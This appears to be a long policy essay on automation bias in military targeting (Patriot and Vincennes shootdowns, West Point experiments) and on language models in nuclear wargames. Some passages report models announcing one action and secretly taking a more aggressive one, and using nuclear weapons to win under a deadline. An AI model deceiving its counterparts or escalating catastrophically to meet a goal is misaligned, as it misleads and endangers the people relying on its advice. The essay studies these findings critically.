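Suppose 50 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. At the modelled West Point rates, about four of the wrong recommendations would persuade cadets and about nine would persuade civilians. Allowing for the margins of error, the ranges are roughly two to six for cadets and eight to eleven for civilians.

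The number of wrong approvals would be higher than that, because the rates count only people who changed their answer and leave out those who had already made the same mistake as the AI. If cadets' own judgments were right 77 per cent of the time, they would share the AI's mistake in about 12 of the 50 cases. Adding the four cases in which the AI persuaded them makes 16 wrong approvals. This assumes that cadets and the AI make mistakes independently. A blurred image or a misleading shadow may well fool both, and a human check would then catch fewer errors.

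A reviewer could let fewer errors through by rejecting more recommendations, but would also miss more real targets. Rejecting one in ten of the 950 correct recommendations would mean missing 95 targets, some of which might be rocket launchers about to fire.

How often people follow wrong advice also depends on how often the system gives it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking stops seeming worthwhile. A reviewer who has found no mistakes in a month may check far less carefully than one who finds a mistake in every 20 targets and expects another soon.

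Better software can lead to more wrong strikes, which is sometimes called a paradox, but it doesn't have to. If the error rate in the example fell from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the software would make 10 errors instead of 50. People would have to be misled by more than 41 per cent of them before the total exceeded the original four. That is plausible for a bored reviewer with 20 seconds a name, but seems unlikely for a careful one with the footage open.

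The review also suggests that the aircraft experiments may understate automation bias in practice. Their AI was wrong half the time, and no army would knowingly field a system that inaccurate. Users of a real system would have seen it be right many times before it gave them wrong advice.

### Why rates in war could differ

In the aircraft experiments, people had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. An analyst using Maven sees the yellow box as soon as the image appears, and may never form a separate opinion. This probably makes following the software more common than the experiments imply. The Australian trainees saw the labels from the start and still ignored them, but they could check the labels against what a person on the screen was holding. An officer looking at a score built from phone records has no comparable check. Even in the aircraft task, people switched about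 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and the main test of automation bias left those rounds out. As in the aircraft experiments, an army could have analysts record their own identification before the software shows its answer, though this would take some of the time the software saves.

The experiments also didn't test the effects of high volume or fatigue. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. Someone who spends 20 seconds on each target would review 1,440 in an eight-hour shift, and none of these experiments measured how carefully people examine the thousandth. The participants weren't afraid either, and it is hard to say what effect fear would have, because a frightened gunner might accept any answer the machine gives or might fire before reading it. An article at the Modern War Institute argues that last-moment human overrides are the least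 reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information is incomplete.

Participants in the experiments were free to disagree with the machine, whereas soldiers follow procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures required personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted, the results could be just as bad, but the fault would lie with the organisation rather than the operator's psychology. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. Even without such a requirement, if superiors count how many targets each cell approves per hour but not how many mistakes it catches, most people will infer that they are expected to approve targets quickly.

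Most importantly, these experiments measured how people use advice, not what they overlook when the software gives none. In the aircraft task, participants who got no advice couldn't revise their answer, so Kahn and colleagues could not observe errors of omission. Researchers could easily design an experiment to do so. They could give analysts a satellite image in which the software had marked three launchers, missed a fourth and put no warning on a school next door, and then count how many analysts noticed the school.

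## What makes human supervision of weapons fail or work?

Accident investigations show how crews behave when the danger is real and they have a minute or less to decide. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft after accepting the system's wrong labels. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner after reporting that it was diving towards them, although their own screens showed it climbing. Few people investigate cases where a crew corrects a machine or rightly trusts it, so accident investigations don't show how often supervision fails.

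### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both of the jet's crew.

The operators had little information to check the label against. A friendly aircraft should answer a coded radio query known as identification friend or foe (IFF), but the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power, although FlightGlobal reported that it seemed to the aircrew to be working. Parts of the battery's communications system were still on their way to the Gulf, so it was in "autonomous mode", meaning that it was cut off from other units, not that it fired by itself. The operators had about one minute to decide. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Army trained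 Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the operators had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Some ten days later, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. This time the system had labelled the aircraft a ballistic missile. Jeffrey Ding explains in *Machine Failing* (2024) that Patriot radars that were close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody died.

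The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine Patriot engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in the war. Adding the two friendly aircraft that the Patriot fired at makes 11, so about 18 per cent of its engagements were against its own side. Ding puts the share at a quarter, or three of 12, but that includes the F-16, which the Patriot didn't fire at.

The board blamed IFF equipment that had already performed poorly in exercises, and weak data links that could leave a battery "very much alone". It also blamed a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks, although the war involved only nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition flights. Ding notes that testers had already found that a Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor taught operators about it.

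### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late, from an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Data tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which links radar, computers and weapons, let investigators compare what the screens had shown with what the crew remembered.

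The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, traces the misidentification of the airliner as a fighter to one operator's equipment. He selected the airliner as it took off, but his device kept reading identification codes from the area near the airport for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew away. It probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, which was sending a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced an F-14, and someone put that label on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

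Two people had a chance to correct him. A sailor looked for the flight in the published schedule but didn't find it. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, this was partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and the time zones were confusing. An officer stood and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

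When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, a sailor began reporting that it was losing height, although his own screen showed it was still climbing. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said later. Rogers had decided not to fire when the airliner was 20 miles away. He now had less than a minute to decide, and he fired.

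Nobody has settled why the sailor got the altitude wrong. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the data to fit that expectation. The sailor may also have read out the shrinking distance as if it were altitude. Ding describes another theory, from a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. Aegis gave the airliner a new track number and its old number went to an American aircraft landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked about the old number got data on the wrong plane. Fogarty found no such mix-up, but his finding concerned duplicates of the new number. In his own timeline, an operator called up the old number and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away.

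The displays made any of these mistakes easier to make. The large screen couldn't show altitude in real time, and operators had to compare successive numbers in their heads or on paper to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this directly. After the shootdown, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into one.

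### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Kahn and colleagues' 2026 paper on West Point cadets repeats this and adds that the crew rejected the system's output, which would make the case an example of algorithm aversion.

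The official investigation doesn't support that account. Crowe wrote that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". A crew member gave the contact its first label, "unknown, assumed enemy". Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code. The code alone was weak evidence that the aircraft was civilian, since any aircraft can send one and Iranian military aircraft sometimes did.

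So the crew believed a misleading reading from one instrument and ignored an accurate one from another, rather than overruling a correct conclusion from the machine. Fogarty did think that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. The Vincennes is therefore good evidence that relying too little on accurate data can kill, as relying too much on a wrong label did in Kuwait, but it does little to show that the crew distrusted machines.

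### The user, the design and the organisation

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita identify three causes of automation bias. The first is the user's own knowledge and confidence. In 2016 a Tesla driver died while watching a film with Autopilot on, having ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. The second is technical design, including the information a system gives its users. Boeing added stabilising software to its 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. The third is the organisation, which they illustrate by comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, two systems with much the same range of manual and automatic modes.

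| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Guidance from 2002 makes automatic engagement the default | Several sailors work on identifying a contact, and can do so manually even in automatic modes |
| Training | Rote drills that encouraged trust in the system | A 1991 manual warns that IFF equipment may fail |
| Accident | Crews accepted wrong labels | Crew misreported correct altitude data |

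The contrast is plausible, but the manual dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't show how the Navy had trained that crew. Under the manual, sailors must also assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they receive no correct IFF reply. This rule reflects scepticism about the equipment, but it would not have saved the Tornado.

Operators' training may matter more than the weapon's formal mode. In some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. A researcher quoted by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita called such a system "de facto a fully automated system" when its operators are badly trained.

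The three causes also reinforce each other. The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the label because the Army had taught them to, and the label was wrong partly because the software used generic criteria for anti-radiation missiles instead of ones based on Iraq's known weapons. Ding puts the most weight on design, particularly on a procurement process in which operators first try software near the end, when changes cost too much. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. The Army fielded the system anyway because it had already spent the money.

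Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) draws a similar conclusion for AI. It argues that certification should come before the Pentagon awards a contract, because fielding a system largely fixes the conditions for oversight. Ding's evidence is four American cases, three of them accidents, in which several causes were at work. But another of his examples is hard to blame on operators. In 1991 a Patriot failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot's software had lost precision after running too long, an error that more attentive soldiers could hardly have seen on their screens. Engineers had already written a patch.

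### Why is it hard to watch a machine that rarely fails?

After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army set up the Patriot Vigilance Project to examine operators' alertness and discipline. The researchers ended up studying 20 years of the Patriot's development and warned against blaming the crews too much.

Human supervision fails partly because people struggle to stay alert for rare errors. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. More accurate software makes this harder because errors become rarer. If an operator checks 50 labels in a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, a mistake comes up about once in 20 shifts. If the software made a tenth as many errors, one would come up about once in 200 shifts, or roughly once in a working year, and many operators would change posts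 without ever seeing one.

People also lose skills they rarely practice. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* that engineers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the hard parts, with less practice. The usual example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, a situation automation had made very rare, and a flood of warnings made it hard to understand what was happening.

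People take over from software at a bad moment because software tends to fail when its information is poor, and the person usually has the same poor information. The Patriot crew had to correct the machine when the IFF signal was missing and they could not reach headquarters.

The Vincennes crew had far too much to do when they shot down the airliner, so boredom doesn't explain their mistake. As the airliner approached, Rogers was fighting gunboats, dealing with a jammed gun and commanding two other ships. A hard turn at 30 knots sent books and loose equipment falling in the control room. Any remedy has to work both in long, dull periods and in brief moments of overload.

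### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

If people record their own judgment before they see the software's, its label can't shape what they look for. Aboard the Vincennes, the aircraft was labeled an F-14 early, and the crew interpreted later information in light of that label. In the aircraft-identification experiments by Kahn and colleagues, all the civilians and cadets gave their own judgment first, so the results don't show whether this order helps. Recording a judgment first would suit the review of a building as a possible target better than a one-minute engagement.

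Displays of confidence and error rates are meant to show people when to be suspicious, but an overall error rate can hide how many warnings are false when real threats are rare. Suppose the Patriot had mislabelled only one flight in 10,000 as a missile. Over 41,000 flights, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have pointed at friendly aircraft. A screen reading "99.99 per cent accurate" would have badly misled the operator. The West Point cadets read how thoroughly their adviser had been tested but did not see its real error rate.

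Researchers have tested explanations more directly on military personnel than any other remedy, but the experiments in Israel measured how willing participants were to approve strikes, not how many mistakes they caught. Evidence from medicine gives reason to doubt that explanations help people catch mistakes. Doctors who saw a biased AI model's predictions were about nine percentage points less accurate than without them, even when the predictions came with explanations.

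A second reviewer helps only if they examine the evidence separately. If two people each miss one wrong target in five and their mistakes are independent, together they miss one in 25, but if the second just accepts the first's judgment, they still miss one in five. On the Vincennes, three other crew members backed the report that the airliner was descending, but Crowe wasn't sure they had reached that conclusion independently. The nearby frigate USS Sides had its own radar. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, and some of his crew thought it was a pilgrim flight. The published timeline, parts of which are blacked out, doesn't show anyone telling the Vincennes this.

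*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the same weakness in a case without AI. Ramos was a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same direction. He authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

Capping the number of targets per reviewer would protect the time for each decision, but experiments so far haven't varied the number of targets enough to show where to set the cap. The cap should probably also account for a reviewer's other duties. On the Vincennes, the officer advising Rogers on air threats was also relaying reports by radio, and Fogarty recommended taking that job away from him.

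Limits on where, when and at what a weapon may fire by itself work even if nobody is paying attention. The evidence for them comes from accident inquiries, not experiments. The British board wanted much tighter criteria for classifying a missile, and the Defense Science Board wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft. But a corridor protects an aircraft only if crews respect it. Flight 655 was inside its assigned 20-mile-wide airway, but Rogers still found it suspicious because it was three or four miles from the centre line. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work in structured airspace or over open ocean, where there is less clutter than in a city. Both shootdowns suggest that this depends on how many friendly and civilian aircraft are nearby.

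The last remedy is to train people with advice that is deliberately wrong. This gives them practice at rejecting bad advice and reminds them that the machine can fail. Lyell and Coiera's finding about automation of varying accuracy offers some indirect support. Fogarty proposed similar training, with missile exercises in which some of the incoming drones would fly like airliners. Earlier Aegis tests had been much less demanding, and government auditors found that crews could work out roughly where and when the next threat would appear. But realistic practice doesn't always prevent mistakes. Eight weeks before the shootdown, the Vincennes had taken part in an exercise in the Philippines that required its crew to pick out attackers among ordinary air traffic.

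### Can a human check make things worse?

If the software is accurate enough, a person who checks its recommendations may add more mistakes than they remove. Suppose 950 of 1,000 recommendations are right. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 4 per cent of those adds 38 mistakes, and so must catch more than 38 of the 50 wrong recommendations to reduce the total. If 990 are right, wrongly rejecting 1 per cent of them adds about 10 mistakes, as many as the reviewer could remove by catching every wrong recommendation.

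This counts missing a rocket launcher and killing a family as equally bad mistakes. Someone who considers a wrongful strike ten times as bad as a missed target would think the first reviewer worthwhile after catching four bad recommendations. With an incoming missile, failing to hit the target may be the worse mistake, because the missile can sink the ship. So the objection is strongest in missile defence and much weaker for planned strikes on people and buildings.

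The usual reply is that only a person can take responsibility for a decision. Ramos immediately took responsibility for the mistake, telling his commander that the decision had been his own. He would have welcomed software that flagged contradictions in the reports, but not software that made the decision.

Having a person decide has not always led to accountability. Fogarty recommended no action against anyone on the Vincennes. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, issued a mild letter of censure to the officer who had passed on the false altitude reports, but the secretary of defense had the letter withdrawn. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker and ten sailors died. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, although investigators had also blamed its touch-screen controls. Ding points out that the people who had developed and bought the software faced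 no consequences.

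## What do wargames played by or with AI show?

A commander planning a campaign has more time than a crew facing a missile, but may have to choose between options written by software. US Central Command reportedly ran simulated battles with Claude during the war against Iran. Since at least 2024, researchers have tested language models as players in crisis games, usually against other models. Some models made headlines by using nuclear weapons in most of their games. The results depend heavily on the rules and on what the researchers told the models, and they are much better evidence about models than about the officers who might take a model's advice.

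### The first studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Schneider and colleagues ran games in which a single model played all eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to a nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, escalated the conflict, raising its intensity or scope, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in when they did so. Nuclear attacks were rare, and Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were more common than escalatory ones.

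The researchers scored each action, from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike, so one strike outweighs 29 such steps. The scale seems a fair measure of harm, but a country could get a high average by being belligerent every day or by being peaceful for 13 days and catastrophic on one.

GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models. It was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. This is weak evidence, from a single model, that RLHF makes models more restrained.

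The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame without nuclear options about a crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted their choices. Most later studies have no such human comparison.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, built a longer and more elaborate game for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

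On each turn a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time. The models could choose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. They saw the actions described in words, without the numbers Payne used to rank them.

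Announcements and actions were separate, so Payne could look for deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it was usually more aggressive than it had announced. Payne was surprised by how easily the models grasped the potential of deception, according to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026).

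In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets. In 76 per cent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike, the kind that destroys cities. The only game without tactical use was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The list of actions included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their positions before the crisis, which made up 6.9 per cent of all choices.

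### What does "95 per cent of games" mean?

A game counts towards the 95 per cent if either player used a tactical nuclear weapon. Each model's own rate is lower. Every model played 14 times, counting its game against itself as two because it played both sides.

| | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
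| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| At least one side, per game | 95% | 76% | 14% |

The three models' rates for tactical nuclear use come to 32 out of 42, or about three-quarters. If two players each have a three-quarters chance of using a nuclear weapon and decide independently, at least one will do so in 94 per cent of games. Three-quarters is still a very high rate, but the individual models differed more than "95 per cent" suggests.

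The figures for all-out war are more misleading, because GPT-5.2 never chose it. Payne wanted to see how the models would handle accidents, so whenever a model took a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising that action by one to three steps. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, and in another it chose several tactical strikes. The program turned both into all-out nuclear war. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

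An online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate the conflict. The 21 games had 46 accidents, and Payne's charts include their results in the models' totals. Some of the tactical nuclear use may therefore have been accidental too, because a tactical strike is only one step above threatening the enemy's forces with nuclear weapons. The critique also notes that even the most aggressive model used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in at most 11 per cent of its actions.

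The rule also had the odd effect of making an accident more likely when the model itself rated the risk of miscalculation higher. The chance of an accident was 5 per cent if the model rated that risk "low" and 15 per cent if it rated it "high".

### Deadlines

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight that had a deadline. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline and in one of its six open-ended appearances (its game against itself counts as two). In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was losing on the last turn, reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

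Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, and that testers should vary the time limits. This seems right, though Payne acknowledges that the games don't isolate the effect of a deadline. The scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, the player was told that an enemy nuclear attack was coming and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the end of the country's independence.

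The minerals contest is better evidence because neither country's survival was at stake. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in both of its games there. Payne reports that in early rounds of the first-strike scenario, before the program enforced the deadline, GPT-5.2 held back despite the briefing. That makes a real deadline effect more likely, but there were very few games.

### Did the rules favour escalation?

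In this game, a state gained territory by taking a more escalatory action than its opponent, and a bigger gap between the two actions meant a bigger gain. A large enough lead ended the game, and victory depended on territory, not on how many people survived. A strategic nuclear threat had its full effect on territory only after someone had used a tactical nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, so a player could win by destroying the other side's cities first.

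The briefings also described penalties for backing down. In one scenario, allies would defect if the player looked weak. In another, a retreat by the leading power would bring challenges from all over the world. A model that never made a concession may simply have been responding to these incentives. A person who wanted to win might have played in much the same way, but Payne had no human players, so nobody can say how differently people would have behaved.

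But the models didn't always do what the briefing suggested. In a first-strike game against Gemini, Claude opened by sending its forces back to their starting positions. It wrote that confidence in the intelligence about an attack was only moderate, and that acting on a mistake could start the war it was trying to prevent. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2 in the same scenario, launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn.

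A simulation with more realistic scenarios had less extreme results. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, describes hundreds of runs of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a larger one involving Russia in 2035. Nuclear use tended to come when a side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, and it usually stayed limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

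Keay reports that tabletop exercises with people pointed to a similar threshold for nuclear use. But he had given the model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames to work with, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. The results may have been similar partly because the model and the people drew on the same ideas.

### The same questions asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a game. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the model chose whether to advise a nuclear-armed state to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. Eight models answered each version of each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

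The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers on escalation, and almost all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer version than the one Payne tested, never did. GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its appearances in Payne's games but hardly ever recommended them in this study.

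Part of the difference comes from how nuclear use is counted. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 47 per cent of the games would include at least one nuclear strike. The rest of the difference presumably arises because the models had an opponent, a running score and sometimes a deadline. Both rates are high enough to matter, because a staff that consults a model hundreds of times in a crisis will get some of its rare answers.

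Asking a model the same question again often produced a different recommendation. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asks once sees one answer with a short justification and has no sign that the next might be the opposite. Asking five times is an easy way to reveal this instability, but it doesn't show whether a consistent recommendation is sound. Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also recommended nuclear use most often.

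The models chose nuclear options much more often when advising some countries than others. Across the eight models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. In a sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

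Wording had a smaller effect. A sentence about a threat to the state's survival, followed by one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, increased the share of nuclear options by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It made no significant difference to the other five models.

The models' answers also depended on the options they were given. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 19 per cent of the escalation cases and in 14 of 24 answers on arms control. In all 14, they proposed cooperating under certain conditions, whereas the original question had offered only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate". A planner who gives a model a fixed list of options may therefore get an extreme answer that the model would otherwise have avoided.

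The language of the prompt can also change the recommendation. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked three Claude models for decisions in scenarios where their side was equal or superior to the enemy. The models launched nuclear weapons in 52 of 180 runs in English and 5 of 180 in Japanese. In a desperate scenario, Claude Opus launched in 90 per cent of the English runs and 43 per cent of the Japanese ones. Gemini Flash 3 showed no such effect. Allied officers who asked the same question in different languages might receive different advice without knowing it.

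These later studies changed the test as well as the models, so they can't show whether newer models are more restrained than the ones Payne used. Finding out would require rerunning his games with newer models and keeping everything else the same.

### Changing the instructions

Wording can make a model less aggressive as well as more. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated a version of the Rivera game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words, and also tried adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

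| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Add a summary of research on escalation | not reported | 8% |
| Ask the model to balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Telling the model what scholars know about escalation did little to reduce it. Instructing the model to write a de-escalation plan before acting did much more, and with that instruction it took no nuclear actions. Without the instruction, it took an average of 0.08 nuclear actions per country in each game, or roughly six across ten games with eight countries. Conflict still grew over the 14 days with the instruction, but the average escalation score on the last day was 6.5, compared with 11.1 without it.

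Elbaum and Panter's evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one model, and their score did not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost.

The experiment is more convincing as evidence that a system's instructions can affect escalation. Fewer than 50 words of instructions, which the person reading the advice might never see, more than halved the escalation. Different instructions could presumably increase it. An officer who receives a list of options from such a system therefore has as much reason to ask who wrote its instructions as which model it runs on.

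### Data on models or data on people?

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, object to treating games between models as wargames. A wargame puts people in a situation for which there is little real evidence, such as a nuclear crisis, to find out how they think under pressure. Much of its value comes from the discussion afterwards, when players explain what worried them and what they overlooked. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that a game without people yields data on language models but little evidence of how a war between human leaders would go.

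It isn't surprising that models escalate. They learn from published writing, and the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, resolve and commitment. Much less has been written about how to accept defeat or how to end a nuclear war after limited use. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on the enemy believing them. Doubts that officials express in private rarely reach the training data.

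This explanation is plausible, and some of the other results fit it. GPT-4-Base, which was trained on text but had no RLHF, escalated most in the Rivera games. Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may well differ from English, which could explain why Claude launched less often in Japanese. But nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example by training two copies of a model on different collections of strategic writing. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two nuclear-armed AI players and argue that the cause is still unknown and that researchers should find it.

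Payne thinks RLHF may explain why GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and why, even under a deadline, it described its nuclear strikes as limited to military targets. On this view, RLHF sets a threshold that enough pressure can overcome. Payne can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. Panda and Reddie also read him as suggesting that RLHF makes models more prone to escalate, which is closer to the opposite of his hypothesis.

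Payne argues that models can play thousands of wargames that would be too expensive to run with people. He thinks strategists can use them to explore how deterrence might fail, as long as researchers first establish where models reason like people and where they don't. He also wants to know how the models themselves behave. Payne (2026), in *Shall we play a game?*, says that nobody is handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT, but that models are starting to offer "decision-support to human strategists" and will soon play a part in combat decisions at lower levels of escalation.

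Panda and Reddie accept that such games can teach researchers about models, so the disagreement is mostly about using them to predict human behaviour, where the objection is strong. Margo Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how strange people are. Calibrating a model against people is also hard, because the result depends on which people are chosen. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares six models with groups of American students, who may not decide as a general or a president would.

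An army that wants to use models for decision support needs data on models, but the games mostly tested them in a different role from advising. Payne's models played leaders trying to win. A model that advises a commander would list several options and explain their risks, and a person would choose. A model that fights ruthlessly when told to win might give balanced advice when asked for it, or it might give bad advice that sounds balanced, which a tournament between models can't reveal.

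Panda and Reddie would rather use AI to prepare and support games between people. It could write scenarios, answer players' requests for information, help them think through an enemy's likely responses and search the transcripts afterwards. People would still make the decisions, but AI would influence them if it wrote the intelligence reports that affect which options look reasonable, or helped the referee decide which options work.

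In *Position*, Matlin (2026) raises this problem for open-ended games, where a model's text can determine both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. In the Rivera games, for instance, a language model also updated the state of the world at the end of each day. Matlin argues that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning or policy without a safety case, a documented argument that outsiders can audit. For now, Matlin would use such games only to look for faults in the models.

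### Fifteen attachés against ChatGPT

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played against ChatGPT, which acted as Russia. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard under naval escort. Over five turns, ChatGPT had Russia block an inspection with armed coast guard vessels, ban exports of Arctic crude oil, release staged video and send unmanned vehicles to map undersea cables.

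ChatGPT never made a nuclear threat. The institute's instructions included a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. With that penalty, ChatGPT kept the crisis below open war, even though it was an older model than Payne's, but the scenario was also much milder than most of his. Specialists on Russia thought ChatGPT was too calm, without the sudden, disproportionate moves and personal threats they associate with the Kremlin. The instructions also left out Russian military intelligence, which may be why there was less aggressive covert action than the specialists expected.

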